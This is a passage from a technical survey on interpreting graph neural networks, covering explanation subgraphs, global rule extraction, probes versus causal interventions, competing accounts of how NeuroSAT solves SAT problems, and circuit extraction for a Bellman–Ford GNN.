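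The proposition also doesn't cover networks that aggregate with a mean, maximum or minimum. *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?* (2018) showed that a mean or a maximum gives the same result for a node with one red and one green neighbour as for a node with two of each. According to Navuluru and colleagues, no encoding can fix this. A minimum is a maximum with the signs reversed, so it has the same limitation. In the triangle, raising s–b from 5 to 6 has no effect on a Bellman–Ford network. That network can therefore have a small explanation that still holds after this kind of change, but the explanation leaves out the comparison with s–b.

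Self-explainable GNNs can also fall outside the proposition, because the extractor can discard part of the graph before the classifier runs. The discarded edges must have scores of exactly 0, or some of their information still reaches the classifier. Azzolin and colleagues added exact zeros to several designs. With RAGE, faithfulness rose from 33% to 46% on BBBP, a dataset of molecules labelled by whether they cross the blood–brain barrier. With GSAT, training broke down on Motif2, and accuracy fell from 92% to 53%. Even a perfectly faithful subgraph from such a network would not show how the extractor chose it or how the classifier turned it into an answer.

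### The smallest subgraph and the faithful one

Many explainers look for the smallest subgraph that gives the same prediction as the full graph. In *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs*, Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues (2025) call this subgraph a minimal explanation and show that its faithfulness score can be zero.

One example is a classifier that outputs "yes" if a graph has at least one edge. In a graph with 100 edges, any single edge is a minimal explanation because it is enough for a "yes". But deleting that edge leaves 99 others and the answer doesn't change, so the explanation's necessity is zero, and therefore so is its faithfulness. To score above zero, the explanation must contain all 100 edges.

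A second classifier outputs "yes" only if every node has at least one edge. A single edge with its two endpoints meets this condition, so it is also a minimal explanation for the second classifier. When both classifiers output "no", any single node is a minimal explanation for both. The two classifiers therefore have the same minimal explanations on every graph where they agree, and no number of explanations from such graphs would distinguish them. Running both on a graph with an edge and an isolated node would distinguish them, because the first classifier outputs "yes" and the second outputs "no".

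Azzolin and colleagues prove that several self-explainable designs achieve the lowest possible loss when they return minimal explanations, assuming the designs classify perfectly and score every edge exactly 0 or 1. They expect their findings to apply to GNNExplainer and PGExplainer as well.

A stronger kind of explanation, the prime implicant, distinguishes the two classifiers. It is a subgraph that guarantees the prediction no matter how much of the rest of the graph is kept, and removing any part of it loses that guarantee. EST checks the same guarantee on a sample of graphs. On a triangle, one edge is a prime implicant for "at least one edge", but "every node has an edge" needs two, because one edge leaves the third node without any.

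The full set of prime implicants of a propositional formula is enough to reconstruct it. But there can be exponentially many, and finding them means checking the network on every possible subgraph. This is less of a problem when a "yes" depends only on whether some motif is present, as in many GNN benchmarks, because minimal explanations of a "yes" are then always prime implicants.

### Combining many explanations into a rule

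If a full set of explanations can determine a formula, a researcher could respond to these examples by explaining many predictions together instead of one at a time. Evidence from thousands of graphs could be combined into one rule, such as "mutagenic if the molecule contains an NO2 group or several fused rings". Unlike a subgraph, the rule would apply to every input.

GLGExplainer collects PGExplainer's subgraphs, groups similar ones into clusters and fits a logical formula to the clusters. In *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs*, Cavalcante and Rocha (2026) take a similar approach for a simplified type of GNN. For each node, they find a minimal set of node features that preserves the predicted class, then train decision trees on these sets and read rules from the trees.

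GraphTrail, by Armgaan, Dalmia and colleagues (2024), in *GRAPHTRAIL*, builds a rule without using an instance-level explainer first. It has five steps:

1. **Split each graph into computation trees.** A node's computation tree contains every route of up to L steps by which messages reach it in an L-layer network. Nodes with identical trees always end up with identical vectors, so the trees contain everything the network can use. A graph of 20 nodes has only 20 trees, far fewer than its possible subgraphs.
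2. **Score the trees.** GraphTrail estimates the Shapley value of each distinct tree, which here measures how much the tree contributes to the network's performance across the dataset. It stores one vector per tree and the number of times each tree occurs in each graph, so it can test a subset of trees by adding up vectors, without running message passing again.
3. **Keep the k highest-scoring trees.** The user raises k until the results stop improving, which happened at about 50 for most datasets.
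4. **Search for a formula.** An evolutionary algorithm combines the trees using "and", "or", "not" and "exclusive or". It looks for a formula that disagrees with the network on as few graphs as possible, with a penalty for length.
5. **Make the formula readable.** GraphTrail replaces each tree with the subgraph that most often produces it.

The measure of success is again called fidelity, but here it means the share of graphs for which the formula gives the same class as the network. Armgaan and colleagues tested GraphTrail on three sets of molecules and on BAMultiShapes, a set of artificial graphs containing houses, wheels and grids:

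| | BAMultiShapes | MUTAG | Mutagenicity | NCI1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphTrail | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| GLGExplainer | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| GLGExplainer, with one subgraph per cluster | 0.00 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.49 |

In the last row, each of GLGExplainer's clusters is represented by a single readable subgraph. This worked poorly because the subgraphs within a cluster were very different from one another.

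GraphTrail's formula for Mutagenicity included six of the eight general chemical groups that toxicologists associate with mutations. Highlighting NO2 in one molecule after another would not have produced such a list or shown how the groups combine.

*GNNXEMPLAR* (Armgaan, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for node classification in large graphs, where exact subgraphs rarely repeat. The method selects exemplar nodes whose vectors are close to those of many other nodes with the same predicted class. A large language model then writes a short program to separate the nodes near an exemplar from other nodes, revises the program to correct its mistakes, and translates it into English. Fidelity ranged from 0.78 to 0.93 on eight datasets.

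One of these rules exposed an error that the network had learned. In a dataset of users of a question-answering site, inactive users mostly connect to active ones, but GnnXemplar's rule for the inactive class described them as connected to other inactive users. Armgaan and colleagues looked at the network's predictions and found that it was labelling the neighbours of inactive users as inactive too, so the rule matched the network's predictions even though it was wrong about the data.

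### How closely the rules match the network

A rule can match a network most of the time and still describe the wrong algorithm. A fidelity of 0.72 means that the formula disagrees with the network on 28% of the graphs. With two classes, always guessing the network's more common answer would match it on at least half. In the triangle example, if the three weights are drawn uniformly at random from 0 to 1, always taking the next edge with the lowest weight gives the same answer as finding the shortest path on two thirds of triangles.

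*LogicXGNN* (Geng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) argues that the published scores can also be too high, because researchers often compute them before translating the rule into the subgraphs that users see. It scores the final subgraphs instead, giving each class equal weight. By this measure, GraphTrail's rules matched the network on 80% of BAMultiShapes graphs, 66% of Mutagenicity, 60% of NCI1, 50% of BBBP and 35% of IMDB, a set of film-collaboration networks.

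GraphTrail's rules for BBBP matched no molecules because none of their subgraphs was a valid chemical fragment. Its 50% score comes from putting every molecule in the default class, which is correct for one of the two classes and wrong for the other.

Geng and colleagues' alternative, LogicXGNN, scored between 74% and 85% on the same five datasets. It describes each node by the shape of its receptive field and by whether certain entries of its final vector exceed a threshold. A decision tree predicts the network's answer from the descriptions that occur in a graph, and other decision trees translate the descriptions into node features.

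Geng and colleagues report that LogicXGNN recovered the complete rule behind BAMultiShapes, written as "house and wheel, or house and grid, or wheel and grid". But *Reconsidering Faithfulness* describes the dataset as placing graphs with all three motifs in the other class, so the correct rule is "exactly two motifs", whereas the written formula means "at least two". The two rules differ only on graphs with all three motifs. Even the correct rule describes the labels, and the network may have learned something slightly different.

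Armgaan and colleagues acknowledge a further ambiguity in GraphTrail's formulas. Different subgraphs can produce the same computation trees, so replacing one such subgraph with another gives a new formula with identical fidelity. For example, each node in a ring of three has two neighbours, each of which has two neighbours, and so on, and the same is true in a ring of six. If all nodes have the same features, a message-passing network cannot distinguish a node in one ring from a node in the other, so "contains a ring of three" and "contains a ring of six" could be equally good translations of the same formula. The formula could avoid this ambiguity by referring to the trees themselves, but it would be much harder to read.

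GraphTrail also records only whether a pattern is present, not how many times it occurs, so it can't express a rule such as "more blue nodes than red". Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues handle such rules by training a self-explainable GNN together with a simple linear model that receives the totals of the node features. On the task of comparing red and blue nodes, the combined network relied on the linear model, and the researchers could read the comparison from that model's weights. On one set of unfamiliar graphs, accuracy rose from 85% for the self-explainable GNN alone (SMGNN) to 100% for the combination. Because the rule is part of the network's computation, nobody has to fit it to the outputs afterwards.

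### Rules on unfamiliar graphs

A rule that matches perfectly on one set of graphs can fail on another. Suppose a researcher fits a rule to a shortest-path network using only triangles in which the route from s to b through a is shorter than the direct edge. "Shortest path", "most edges" and "shortest next edge" all match the network on these triangles. A search that favors short formulas would return the "most edges" procedure, "add s–a and a–b". On triangles with random weights, that formula would give the shortest distance only one time in six.

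Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, found the same kind of failure in transformers. They trained small transformers to match closing brackets to opening ones, then simplified part of each model, a common step in interpreting one. Reducing certain internal vectors to as few as four dimensions left nearly all predictions unchanged on familiar bracket patterns. On new patterns, the original models were still almost perfect, but the simplified versions often gave different answers. A different simplification erred in the other direction, doing slightly better than the original on deeply nested brackets. These models are not GNNs, and the simplified versions are not logical rules, but the results show that a description can fit familiar data almost perfectly and still mispredict what the network does elsewhere.

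*Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) recommends testing an interpretation on inputs where the proposed mechanism should still work but competing shortcuts fail. The triangle with weights 2, 4 and 5 is such a test for the shortest-path procedure.

For some restricted types of GNN, a rule doesn't have to be fitted. *On the Correspondence Between Monotonic Max-Sum GNNs and Datalog* (2023) proves that each network in one such class is equivalent to a program in Datalog, a language of if–then rules. The class consists of GNNs that aggregate with sums or maximums and meet certain conditions, including that adding facts to the input never removes a prediction. Applying the program's rules once gives the same result as the network on any dataset, including unfamiliar ones.

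*Sound Logical Explanations for Mean Aggregation Graph Neural Networks* (2025) applies a similar idea to GNNs that average their messages. It looks for sound rules, which the network provably follows on every input. On two knowledge graphs, the researchers found averages of 2 and 29 sound rules with no conditions, meaning that the network draws the conclusion whatever the input. They call these rules "clearly absurd" but point out that the network did learn them. On another dataset, which the researchers had created using simple rules, almost no rules of that kind were sound for the trained network, although a rule fitted to its predictions might have looked convincing.

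### Identical outputs from different procedures

Even a rule that matches every output may not describe what happens inside the network. Bellman–Ford and Dijkstra's algorithm, for example, return the same distances on every graph without negative weights. Bellman–Ford updates all the nodes in every round, while Dijkstra's algorithm finalises one node at a time, starting with the nearest. After two rounds, Bellman–Ford has the right distance for every node whose shortest path has at most two edges. After two steps, Dijkstra's algorithm has finalised only two nodes. A rule about final outputs doesn't show which procedure the network runs, and someone needs to know that to predict the effect of adding or removing layers.

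Trained networks sometimes reach correct outputs in unexpected ways. He and colleagues found a network that performed breadth-first search, which finds reachable nodes, by using the shortest-path distance it had already computed.

GnnXemplar's rules leave out another part of the computation, because some of their conditions depend on the classes that the network assigns to a node's neighbours. On BA-Shapes, for instance, one rule classifies a node as outside the houses if at least six of its neighbours are classified that way and some other conditions hold. This rule may predict the network's answer very well, but it doesn't explain how the network classified the neighbours. Armgaan and colleagues write that a fine-grained mechanistic understanding "remains out of reach" for GnnXemplar, because it has access only to the network's node vectors and not to the computation that produced them.

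### What a marked edge rules out

Attribution can still eliminate many candidate algorithms. If deleting a–b changes the output at b from 3 to 5 and everything else stays the same, the network cannot be running a procedure that ignores a–b, such as one that reads only the direct edge from s. If deleting s–a alone also changes the output at b, the network isn't merely counting b and its neighbours. It must also use at least two rounds of ordinary message passing, because s–a can't affect b in one round.

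These conclusions hold even if the altered graph is unlike anything in the training data. The out-of-distribution problem makes it hard to tell why an output changed, but the change still proves that the output depends on the edge in some way, perhaps only through the number of neighbours a node has. The test has to change one edge at a time, because deleting the whole path and seeing the output rise to 5 proves only that the network uses at least one of the path's two edges.

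This may be all the information a chemist needs to choose which part of a molecule to replace. It also shortens a researcher's list of candidate algorithms. But an unmarked edge doesn't rule out candidates in the same way, because the network may have used that edge in a comparison without selecting it, as happens with s–b in the triangle.

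## Comparing a network's internal states with a candidate algorithm

To find out how a network reaches its answers, researchers can run it and a candidate algorithm on the same graphs, then search for the algorithm's intermediate values in the network's node vectors after each round. If the values are there in every round, the algorithm remains a candidate. If they are missing from some round on, the network may be doing something else from that point.

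The comparison needs graphs on which the candidate algorithms have different traces. The triangle can't distinguish Bellman–Ford from Dijkstra's algorithm, because both give b the values 1000, 5 and 3. They can be distinguished on a line of four nodes, a–s–b–c, with edge weights of 1, 2 and 1 and s as the source. Dijkstra's algorithm handles one node per round, starting with s and then its nearest neighbour, a.

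| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both, after round one | 1 | 2 | 1000 |
| Bellman–Ford, after round two | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Dijkstra, after round two | 1 | 2 | 1000 |
| Both, after round three | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Only the value at c after round two distinguishes the procedures.

### Linear probes

A trained network may store a distance in scaled form or spread it over many entries of the node's vector. Researchers therefore fit a linear probe, which estimates the value from a weighted sum of the vector's entries:

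estimate of d(v) = w · h(v) + c

Researchers fit the probe's weights w and constant c on some graphs and test them on others, while the network's own weights stay fixed. Every node shares the same w and c. If the network stores ten times the distance in one entry, the probe can give that entry a weight of 0.1 and the others a weight of 0. Fitting a separate probe for each round shows when a value becomes available.

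Probes can also test for relations between nodes. *Knowledge Probing for Graph Representation Learning* (2024) describes a distance probe, which learns a linear transformation of the node vectors so that the distance between two transformed vectors matches the shortest-path distance between the nodes. Message passing tends to make the vectors of nearby nodes similar, which alone could produce some agreement, so a good score would not mean that the network had searched for paths. Running the same probe on an untrained network gives a useful baseline.

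The probe's complexity matters too, and *Probing Graph Representations* (2023) notes that researchers disagree about whether it should be linear. Suppose the vector at b holds the lengths of both routes, 5 and 3, but not their minimum. A nonlinear probe could compute the minimum and output 3, even though the network never compared the two lengths. A linear probe can't generally compute a minimum, but it may miss a value that the network stores nonlinearly.

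Even a linear probe can measure the wrong quantity. If distant nodes in the test graphs are usually also many edges from the source, a probe for distance may be measuring the number of edges instead. Testing the probe on graphs in which some long routes have few edges would reveal this.

### Why finding a value does not show that the network uses it

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives a small example of a probe that succeeds on values the network ignores. A network receives three numbers, i, j and k, and outputs their sum. It has three hidden neurons:

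| Neuron | Value it holds | With inputs 4, 3 and 2 | Weight in the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | i + j | 7 | 0 |
| 2 | i + j + k | 9 | 1 |
| 3 | k | 2 | 0 |

The network's output comes entirely from neuron 2, and neurons 1 and 3 don't affect it. But because neuron 1 holds i + j exactly and neuron 3 holds k, probes would seem to confirm a guess that the network first adds i and j and then adds k.

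The same thing happens in trained networks. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects, using patching, which replaces an internal vector with the one from a different input. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the vectors for the objects, but patching those vectors no longer changed the prediction. In the middle layers, patching did change the prediction even though probes recovered little about the count, so a failed probe does not prove that a vector is irrelevant.

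*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses, then confirming those hypotheses by intervening on the network. For the Bellman–Ford network, a researcher could change the stored distance at a from 2 to 4 after round one. If the network uses that value as Bellman–Ford does, the output at b should rise from 3 to 5, because the route through a now has length 4 + 1. Circuit extraction also uses interventions, but on the connections inside the network.

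### NeuroSAT and the literal-clause graph

NeuroSAT is a GNN that predicts whether a logical formula can be satisfied, meaning that some choice of true and false for its variables makes the whole formula true. Take this formula:

(x1 or not x2) and (x2 or x3)

Each bracket is a clause, and a literal is a variable or its negation. The formula is true if every clause contains at least one true literal. Setting x1 and x3 to true and x2 to false makes the formula true.

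The literal-clause graph of this formula has six literal nodes (x1, x2, x3 and their negations) and two clause nodes. An edge joins each literal to every clause that contains it, so there are four edges. Each round has two steps:

1. Every clause adds up the messages from its literals and updates its vector.
2. Every literal adds up the messages from its clauses and updates its vector, also using the current vector of its negation.

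The link to the negation lets the network use the constraint that x2 and "not x2" must have opposite values. After the last round, the network computes a vote from each literal's vector and averages the votes to get its prediction.

*Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision* (2018) introduced NeuroSAT, a network trained only on whether each formula was satisfiable. When it classified a formula as satisfiable, a satisfying assignment could almost always be read from its vectors, although the training labels included no assignments. The network uses the same weights in every round, so it can run for more rounds than in training. After training with 26 rounds on formulas of up to 40 variables, it solved some with up to 200 variables when run for hundreds or thousands of rounds.

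This suggests that the network searches for an assignment, but does not show how. Unlike a network trained to imitate Bellman–Ford, NeuroSAT has no intended algorithm, so researchers have to propose candidates themselves.

### A semidefinite relaxation as the candidate

*Understanding GNNs for Boolean Satisfiability through Approximation Algorithms* (Hůla, Mojžíšek and Janota, 2024) compares NeuroSAT with two known methods, including a semidefinite relaxation of MaxSAT, the problem of satisfying as many clauses as possible.

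The relaxation starts by giving each variable a number y that is either 1 or −1. An extra number, y0, stands for "true", so x1 is true if y1 equals y0. An expression in these numbers then scores each clause:

score of (x1 or not x2) = ¼(1 + y0·y1) + ¼(1 − y0·y2) + ¼(1 + y1·y2)

The score is 1 if the assignment satisfies the clause and 0 if it doesn't. The objective to maximise is the sum of the scores of all the clauses. Choosing between 1 and −1 for every variable is a hard discrete problem, so the relaxation replaces each number with a vector of length 1 and each product with an inner product. A solver can then improve the vectors gradually. At the end, a variable counts as true if its vector points in roughly the same direction as the vector for "true".

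If NeuroSAT works like this, its literal vectors should start out scattered and then separate into a true group and a false group, and the objective should rise each round until it reaches the solver's value.

Hůla and colleagues found that the literal vectors in their simplified version of NeuroSAT separate into two clusters. When they removed the voting layer and classified formulas only by how cleanly the vectors split, accuracy was 85%, the same as with the voting layer. The clusters also lay in the same places for different formulas, with true literals close to one average vector and false literals close to another.

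They then tracked the objective on several hundred random formulas with at most two literals per clause. NeuroSAT has no vector for "true", so they estimated one by averaging the vectors of literals that ended up true. The objective rose over the rounds but levelled off below the value a standard solver reached.

The rise in the objective is weaker evidence than it may seem, because it largely follows from the clustering. Once the vectors form two opposite clusters, every inner product is close to 1 or −1, so the objective is close to the number of clauses the corresponding assignment satisfies. Almost any method that moves scattered vectors into two such clusters and finds a good assignment would raise the objective.

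Hůla and colleagues suspected that the remaining gap came from their estimate of the "true" vector. They used a solver to improve the vectors from round 40, which closed the gap for most formulas. But this relaxation is convex, so it has no inferior local optima, and a solver should close the gap from almost any starting point. The individual changes, which they show for one formula, support their explanation better, because the inner products with the "true" vector changed most.

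Another result counts against a close match. When trained to optimise a similar relaxed objective directly, the network classified only about 73% of formulas correctly, and optimising that objective without a network gave about 65%. The network trained on yes-or-no answers reached 85%, so it may be doing something more effective than simply optimising the relaxed objective.

### Belief propagation and the improvements it suggested

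The other candidate was belief propagation, which also passes messages between literals and clauses. For each variable, it estimates the share of satisfying assignments in which that variable is true. The estimates are exact if the graph has no loops. A procedure called decimation turns them into a solution by fixing the variables whose estimates are closest to 0 or 1, simplifying the formula and running the message passing again.

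Hůla and colleagues borrowed from both candidates to improve NeuroSAT without changing its trained weights. Solvers for the relaxation can start from different random vectors, so they ran the network from several random starts. They also added decimation, fixing variables whose vectors ended up close to the average "true" or "false" vector. The table gives the percentage of satisfiable problems solved, with plain belief propagation for comparison:

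| Problem | NeuroSAT, 1 start | NeuroSAT, 32 starts | NeuroSAT, 16 starts and decimation | Belief propagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 40 variables | 80.0 | 89.1 | 94 | 42.3 |
| Latin squares, 9 × 9 | 47.5 | 96 | 100 | 15.0 |
| Latin squares, 8 × 8 | 56.5 | 98.5 | 98.5 | 32.5 |
| Logical circuits | 85.2 | 92.7 | 92.7 | 0.5 |
| Sudoku | 17.5 | 47 | 51.5 | 6.0 |

The last column makes it very unlikely that the network learned plain belief propagation. On logical circuits, belief propagation solved 0.5% of problems, while the network solved 85.2%.

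The comparison with solvers also suggested a training curriculum. Harder problems need more optimisation steps, so Hůla and colleagues began with formulas of five variables and gradually increased the size of the formulas and the number of rounds. The network reached 85% accuracy in 34 minutes, compared with 3 hours 44 minutes without the curriculum and 5 hours 23 minutes for the original implementation.

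These gains are large, but they are weak evidence about which algorithm the network runs. Restarting from a new random point helps almost any search that can get stuck, and training on easy problems first helps many kinds of network. The evidence supports a resemblance, in that NeuroSAT gradually improves an assignment represented as vectors. Hůla and colleagues acknowledge that they have not determined how the messages and updates produce this improvement.

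Follow-up work found a looser match with the semidefinite relaxation. In *Neural Approaches to SAT Solving*, Mojžíšek, Hůla and colleagues (2025) counted unsatisfied clauses after each round in related networks. The count fell quickly at first and then slowly, with occasional rises, as it does in many optimisation methods. But the networks could get stuck in local optima or reach different solutions from different starts. The researchers concluded that any objective the networks implicitly optimise is not convex, unlike the semidefinite relaxation. The 2024 paper had treated the variety of solutions as a similarity to the relaxation, so the analogy is loose enough that the same observation can count for or against it.

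They hope to derive the network's update equations from an explicit objective, but leave this to future work. With such a derivation, a researcher could predict each literal's next vector and compare it with the one the network computes. This would be a much stricter test than checking whether a total goes up.

### A rival account of NeuroSAT

Shoham, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Learning in the Wild*, studied the original NeuroSAT and arrived at a different algorithm. They ran NeuroSAT for 500 rounds on formulas with 500 to 2,000 variables and looked for the directions in which the literal vectors varied most. Two directions accounted for about 98% of the variation, and the main one alone for about 90%.

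Along the main direction, true literals lay on one side of zero and false ones on the other. A literal's distance from zero was related to support, a term from satisfiability research. A variable supports a clause if it alone satisfies that clause. For example, if x, y and z are all true, x supports the clause "x or not y or not z", because changing x would break it. Variables that support no clause can change value without breaking any, and these mostly lay between −2 and 2. From about round 30, the network changed only the vectors of literals in that range.

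Shoham and colleagues rewrote NeuroSAT as a textbook procedure:

1. Set each variable to true if it appears at least as often without "not" as with it, and to false otherwise.
2. Compute the support of every variable during the first 30 rounds.
3. In each later round, flip one variable, choosing variables with low support more often.

This resembles WalkSAT, a standard method that repeatedly picks an unsatisfied clause and flips one of its variables. Strong evidence supports the first step, because the assignment read from the network after one round was identical to the majority assignment on all three sets of formulas.

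The evidence that the network uses support is less direct. On dense random formulas, 76% of cases with a support of one fell in the expected range when the network succeeded, compared with 60% when it narrowly failed and 43% when it ended far from a solution. Shoham and colleagues take this to show that support is closely tied to the network's operation. But a run that goes wrong for some other reason could also produce disordered vectors, so the correlation doesn't show that the network uses support to choose which variables to flip.

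Shoham and colleagues also changed the input, using variables that have the same value in every solution of a formula. They took a formula with about 15,000 clauses and added one that contradicted three such variables, and the network moved all three into the zone of no support. When they chose three variables without fixed values, nothing comparable happened. This shows that the vectors respond to whether a variable's value is fixed, though several procedures could respond in this way.

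They describe their procedure as a guide to the principles behind NeuroSAT, not an exact copy, and make no claim about what guides the first 30 rounds. This is a large omission because the network flips tens of variables per round during that stage and fewer than two afterwards, and its original training used only 26 rounds. The textbook description is therefore specific only about rounds beyond those used in training. The procedure also chooses variables at random, whereas a trained NeuroSAT makes no random choices as it runs, so the random choice stands in for a rule that nobody has identified.

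Shoham and colleagues also trained a simpler student network, with 91% fewer weights, to reproduce NeuroSAT's vectors. They describe its accuracy as identical to NeuroSAT's, but their appendix shows that on hard random formulas with 4.25 clauses per variable, NeuroSAT solved 43% and the student 16%. The student showed the same patterns of support, so those patterns are not enough to account for NeuroSAT's performance.

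NeuroSAT thus has two published descriptions, as the gradual optimisation of vectors and as a search that flips variables one at a time. They may be compatible, since a vector that slowly crosses from one cluster to the other looks like a flip if we record only the literal's truth value. According to *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026), the field has no precise notion of a valid interpretation, and so no agreed standard for settling such a case. A researcher could still narrow it down by moving one literal's vector partway toward the other cluster and checking whether its neighbours respond in proportion, as they would in gradual optimisation, or only once the vector crosses to the other cluster.

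### Compiling Bellman–Ford into a graph attention network

Saldyt and Kambhampati (2025), in *Mind The Gap*, studied graph attention networks (GATs) trained to imitate textbook algorithms, so they had an intended algorithm to compare each network with. For Bellman–Ford and breadth-first search, they also built reference networks by setting the weights directly instead of training them, a method they call neural compilation.

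The compiled Bellman–Ford network keeps four numbers at each node: the best distance so far, whether the search has reached the node, the previous node on the path, and the node's own identifier. After round two in the triangle, b should hold a distance of 3, a mark that the search has reached it, the identifier of a as the previous node, and its own identifier.

A GAT has no built-in minimum operation. Each node scores its neighbours, and the softmax function turns the scores into attention weights that add up to 1. The node then takes a weighted average of what the neighbours send. Compilation makes this average behave like a minimum by giving shorter routes much higher scores. At b in round two, the candidates are 5 through s, 3 through a, and b's old value of 5. If each score is minus the distance, a gets a weight of 0.79 and the average is 3.43. If each score is −10 times the distance,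 a gets nearly all the weight and the average is 3 to several decimal places.

Saldyt and Kambhampati also changed the architecture to include a natural place to add up distances. The standard GAT they used lacks one because edge weights affect the attention given to each neighbour but are not part of what a node receives. The change was not strictly necessary, but it made Bellman–Ford much easier to compile, and in trained networks it raised average accuracy on Bellman–Ford from 86.6% to 90.7%. Without it, some of the processing of edge weights may happen in the decoder, the layers that turn node vectors into an answer. A search of the node vectors alone would then miss part of the algorithm.

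The compiled network shows that an exact solution exists with about 500 weights, but training did not find it. Saldyt and Kambhampati trained networks of this size from 1,024 random starting points, and even with the modified architecture the best reached 88.8% on Bellman–Ford. When they trained compiled networks further, average accuracy fell to just over 80%, although the result depended heavily on the order of the training data.

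### Where the trained networks depart from the algorithm

For the main comparison, Saldyt and Kambhampati trained full-sized GATs at least 128 times on graphs of up to 16 nodes and tested them on larger ones. They included depth-first search, which follows one branch as far as it goes before turning back, whereas breadth-first search expands outward from the source in all directions. They also trained networks on the final answers without the traces.

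| Algorithm | Average accuracy | Best run | Average when trained without traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 94.8% | 99.7% | 98.7% |
| Bellman–Ford | 86.6% | 92.2% | 90.1% |
| Depth-first search | 11.8% | 21.0% | 16.5% |

On graph sizes seen in training, accuracy was about 99% for all three algorithms, so depth-first search failed only on larger graphs. Saldyt and Kambhampati suggest that training finds parallel algorithms, which update many nodes at once, more easily than algorithms that must take one step at a time. To test whether longer traces were the cause, they lengthened the traces of breadth-first search by making it expand one neighbour at a time, and accuracy was still 92.9%. Accuracy for depth-first search was 11.7% even after they simplified its traces.

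The last column shows no sign that traces helped, which is surprising because traces are supposed to teach the network the intermediate steps. The averages with traces pool slightly different training settings, so small differences may mean little.

Saldyt and Kambhampati measured the match to the intended algorithm by comparing the network's predictions of the trace with the true trace at each step, and its attention weights with those the algorithm requires. For Bellman–Ford, each node should attend to the neighbour that offers the shortest total distance. On both measures, the network resembled Bellman–Ford and breadth-first search in the early steps, though only barely in its attention weights, and then diverged from them.

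In general, they found no strong relationship between accuracy and either measure. The clearest case is breadth-first search, whose networks were highly accurate but soon stopped predicting the trace correctly. A user can't infer from high accuracy that a network runs the textbook algorithm, even if it was trained on every step.

For Bellman–Ford, accuracy alone shows that the network does not run the algorithm exactly, since a network that did would score 100% on the larger graphs. Breadth-first search is harder to judge because, as Saldyt and Kambhampati point out, the network may track which nodes it has reached but fail to decode this into a trace prediction. Fitting a new probe to the node vectors would help to test this. If the probe recovered the reached nodes in late rounds, the fault would lie in the decoder.

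The attention comparison has a similar limitation. Once every node has its final value, a network's attention can change without affecting the answer, just as a third round changes nothing in the triangle. Some late mismatches may therefore be harmless, and a mismatch while values are still changing is better evidence that the network follows a different procedure. He et al. looked for a circuit instead and reached a more favourable conclusion about Bellman–Ford.

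### Attention Graphs

Graph transformers are harder to compare with an algorithm because every node can attend to every other node, whether or not an edge joins them, so the input graph no longer determines where information travels. *Towards Mechanistic Interpretability of Graph Transformers via Attention Graphs* (El, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) tried to recover the routes information takes from the attention weights.

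Each layer of a transformer has one or more attention heads, and each head produces a table of how much every node attends to every other. El and colleagues average the tables of the heads in a layer, then multiply the results for successive layers:

A = A(layer 2) × A(layer 1)

The product includes indirect routes. Suppose that in layer two, b gives a weight of 0.7 to a and 0.3 to itself, and that in layer one, a gives 0.6 to s and b gives 0.1 to s. The combined attention from b to s is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.45. The Attention Graph is the table of these combined values.

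El and colleagues trained small transformers, with at most two layers and two heads, to classify nodes in seven datasets of scientific papers, Wikipedia articles and university web pages. They kept only the strongest links in each Attention Graph and used the F1 score (100% for a perfect match) to compare them with the edges of the input graph. Transformers with unrestricted attention scored below 4% on every dataset. Those with a built-in preference for nearby nodes scored between 28% and 86%.

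The two kinds of transformer had similar accuracy on the datasets where linked nodes tend to belong to different classes, but their Attention Graphs differed greatly. When attention favoured nearby nodes, each node attended mainly to itself. When attention was unrestricted, a few "reference nodes" received strong attention from all the others, especially in two-layer networks and on the larger Wikipedia graphs. El and colleagues hypothesise that these networks classify a node by comparing it with the reference nodes.

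The Attention Graph can't confirm this, because it records how strongly nodes attend to one another but not what information passes between them or how the network uses it. Reference nodes would appear whether the network was making a comparison or adding the same background information to every node. El and colleagues acknowledge that multiplying the tables may miss nonlinear steps between layers and that merging all the heads may hide differences between them. The product also leaves out the copy of its own vector that each node carries directly from one layer to the next. If a node's prediction depends mostly on that copy, strong attention to a reference node may have little effect.

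Researchers could test the hypothesis by replacing individual nodes' vectors. If the network compares nodes with the reference nodes, replacing a reference node's vector with that of a node from another class should change the predictions for many other nodes in a consistent way. Replacing an ordinary node's vector should have much less effect.

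## Extracting the circuit that carries out the algorithm

Probes and attention tables describe the values a network holds at each node of the input graph, but not which weights produce them. Circuit extraction looks for those weights by treating the network itself as a graph of neurons, linked wherever one neuron's output feeds into another. It then searches for a small part of the network that gives the same outputs as the whole. In this section, a "connection" is a link between neurons and an "edge" is a link in the input graph.

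MINAR (Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Algorithmic Reasoning), by He and colleagues, is to their knowledge the first attempt at automated circuit discovery in GNNs. Most of its parts come from work on language models. The main test case is a GNN with two message-passing layers and minimum aggregation, trained on two rounds of Bellman–Ford. Message and Update are each a network with two layers of weights and 64 hidden neurons, for a total of 18,240 connections.

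### Patching one connection at a time

The direct way to find out whether a connection matters is activation patching. It needs a clean input and a corrupted one. Researchers run the network on the corrupted input and record the value that every neuron produces. Then they run it on the clean input, but with one connection carrying its corrupted value. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, measure the importance of the connection from neuron i to neuron j as:

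effect(i → j) = | L(clean run, with i → j carrying its corrupted value) − L(clean run) |

Here L is a loss or some other measure of the output. He and colleagues describe a variant that removes the connection altogether.

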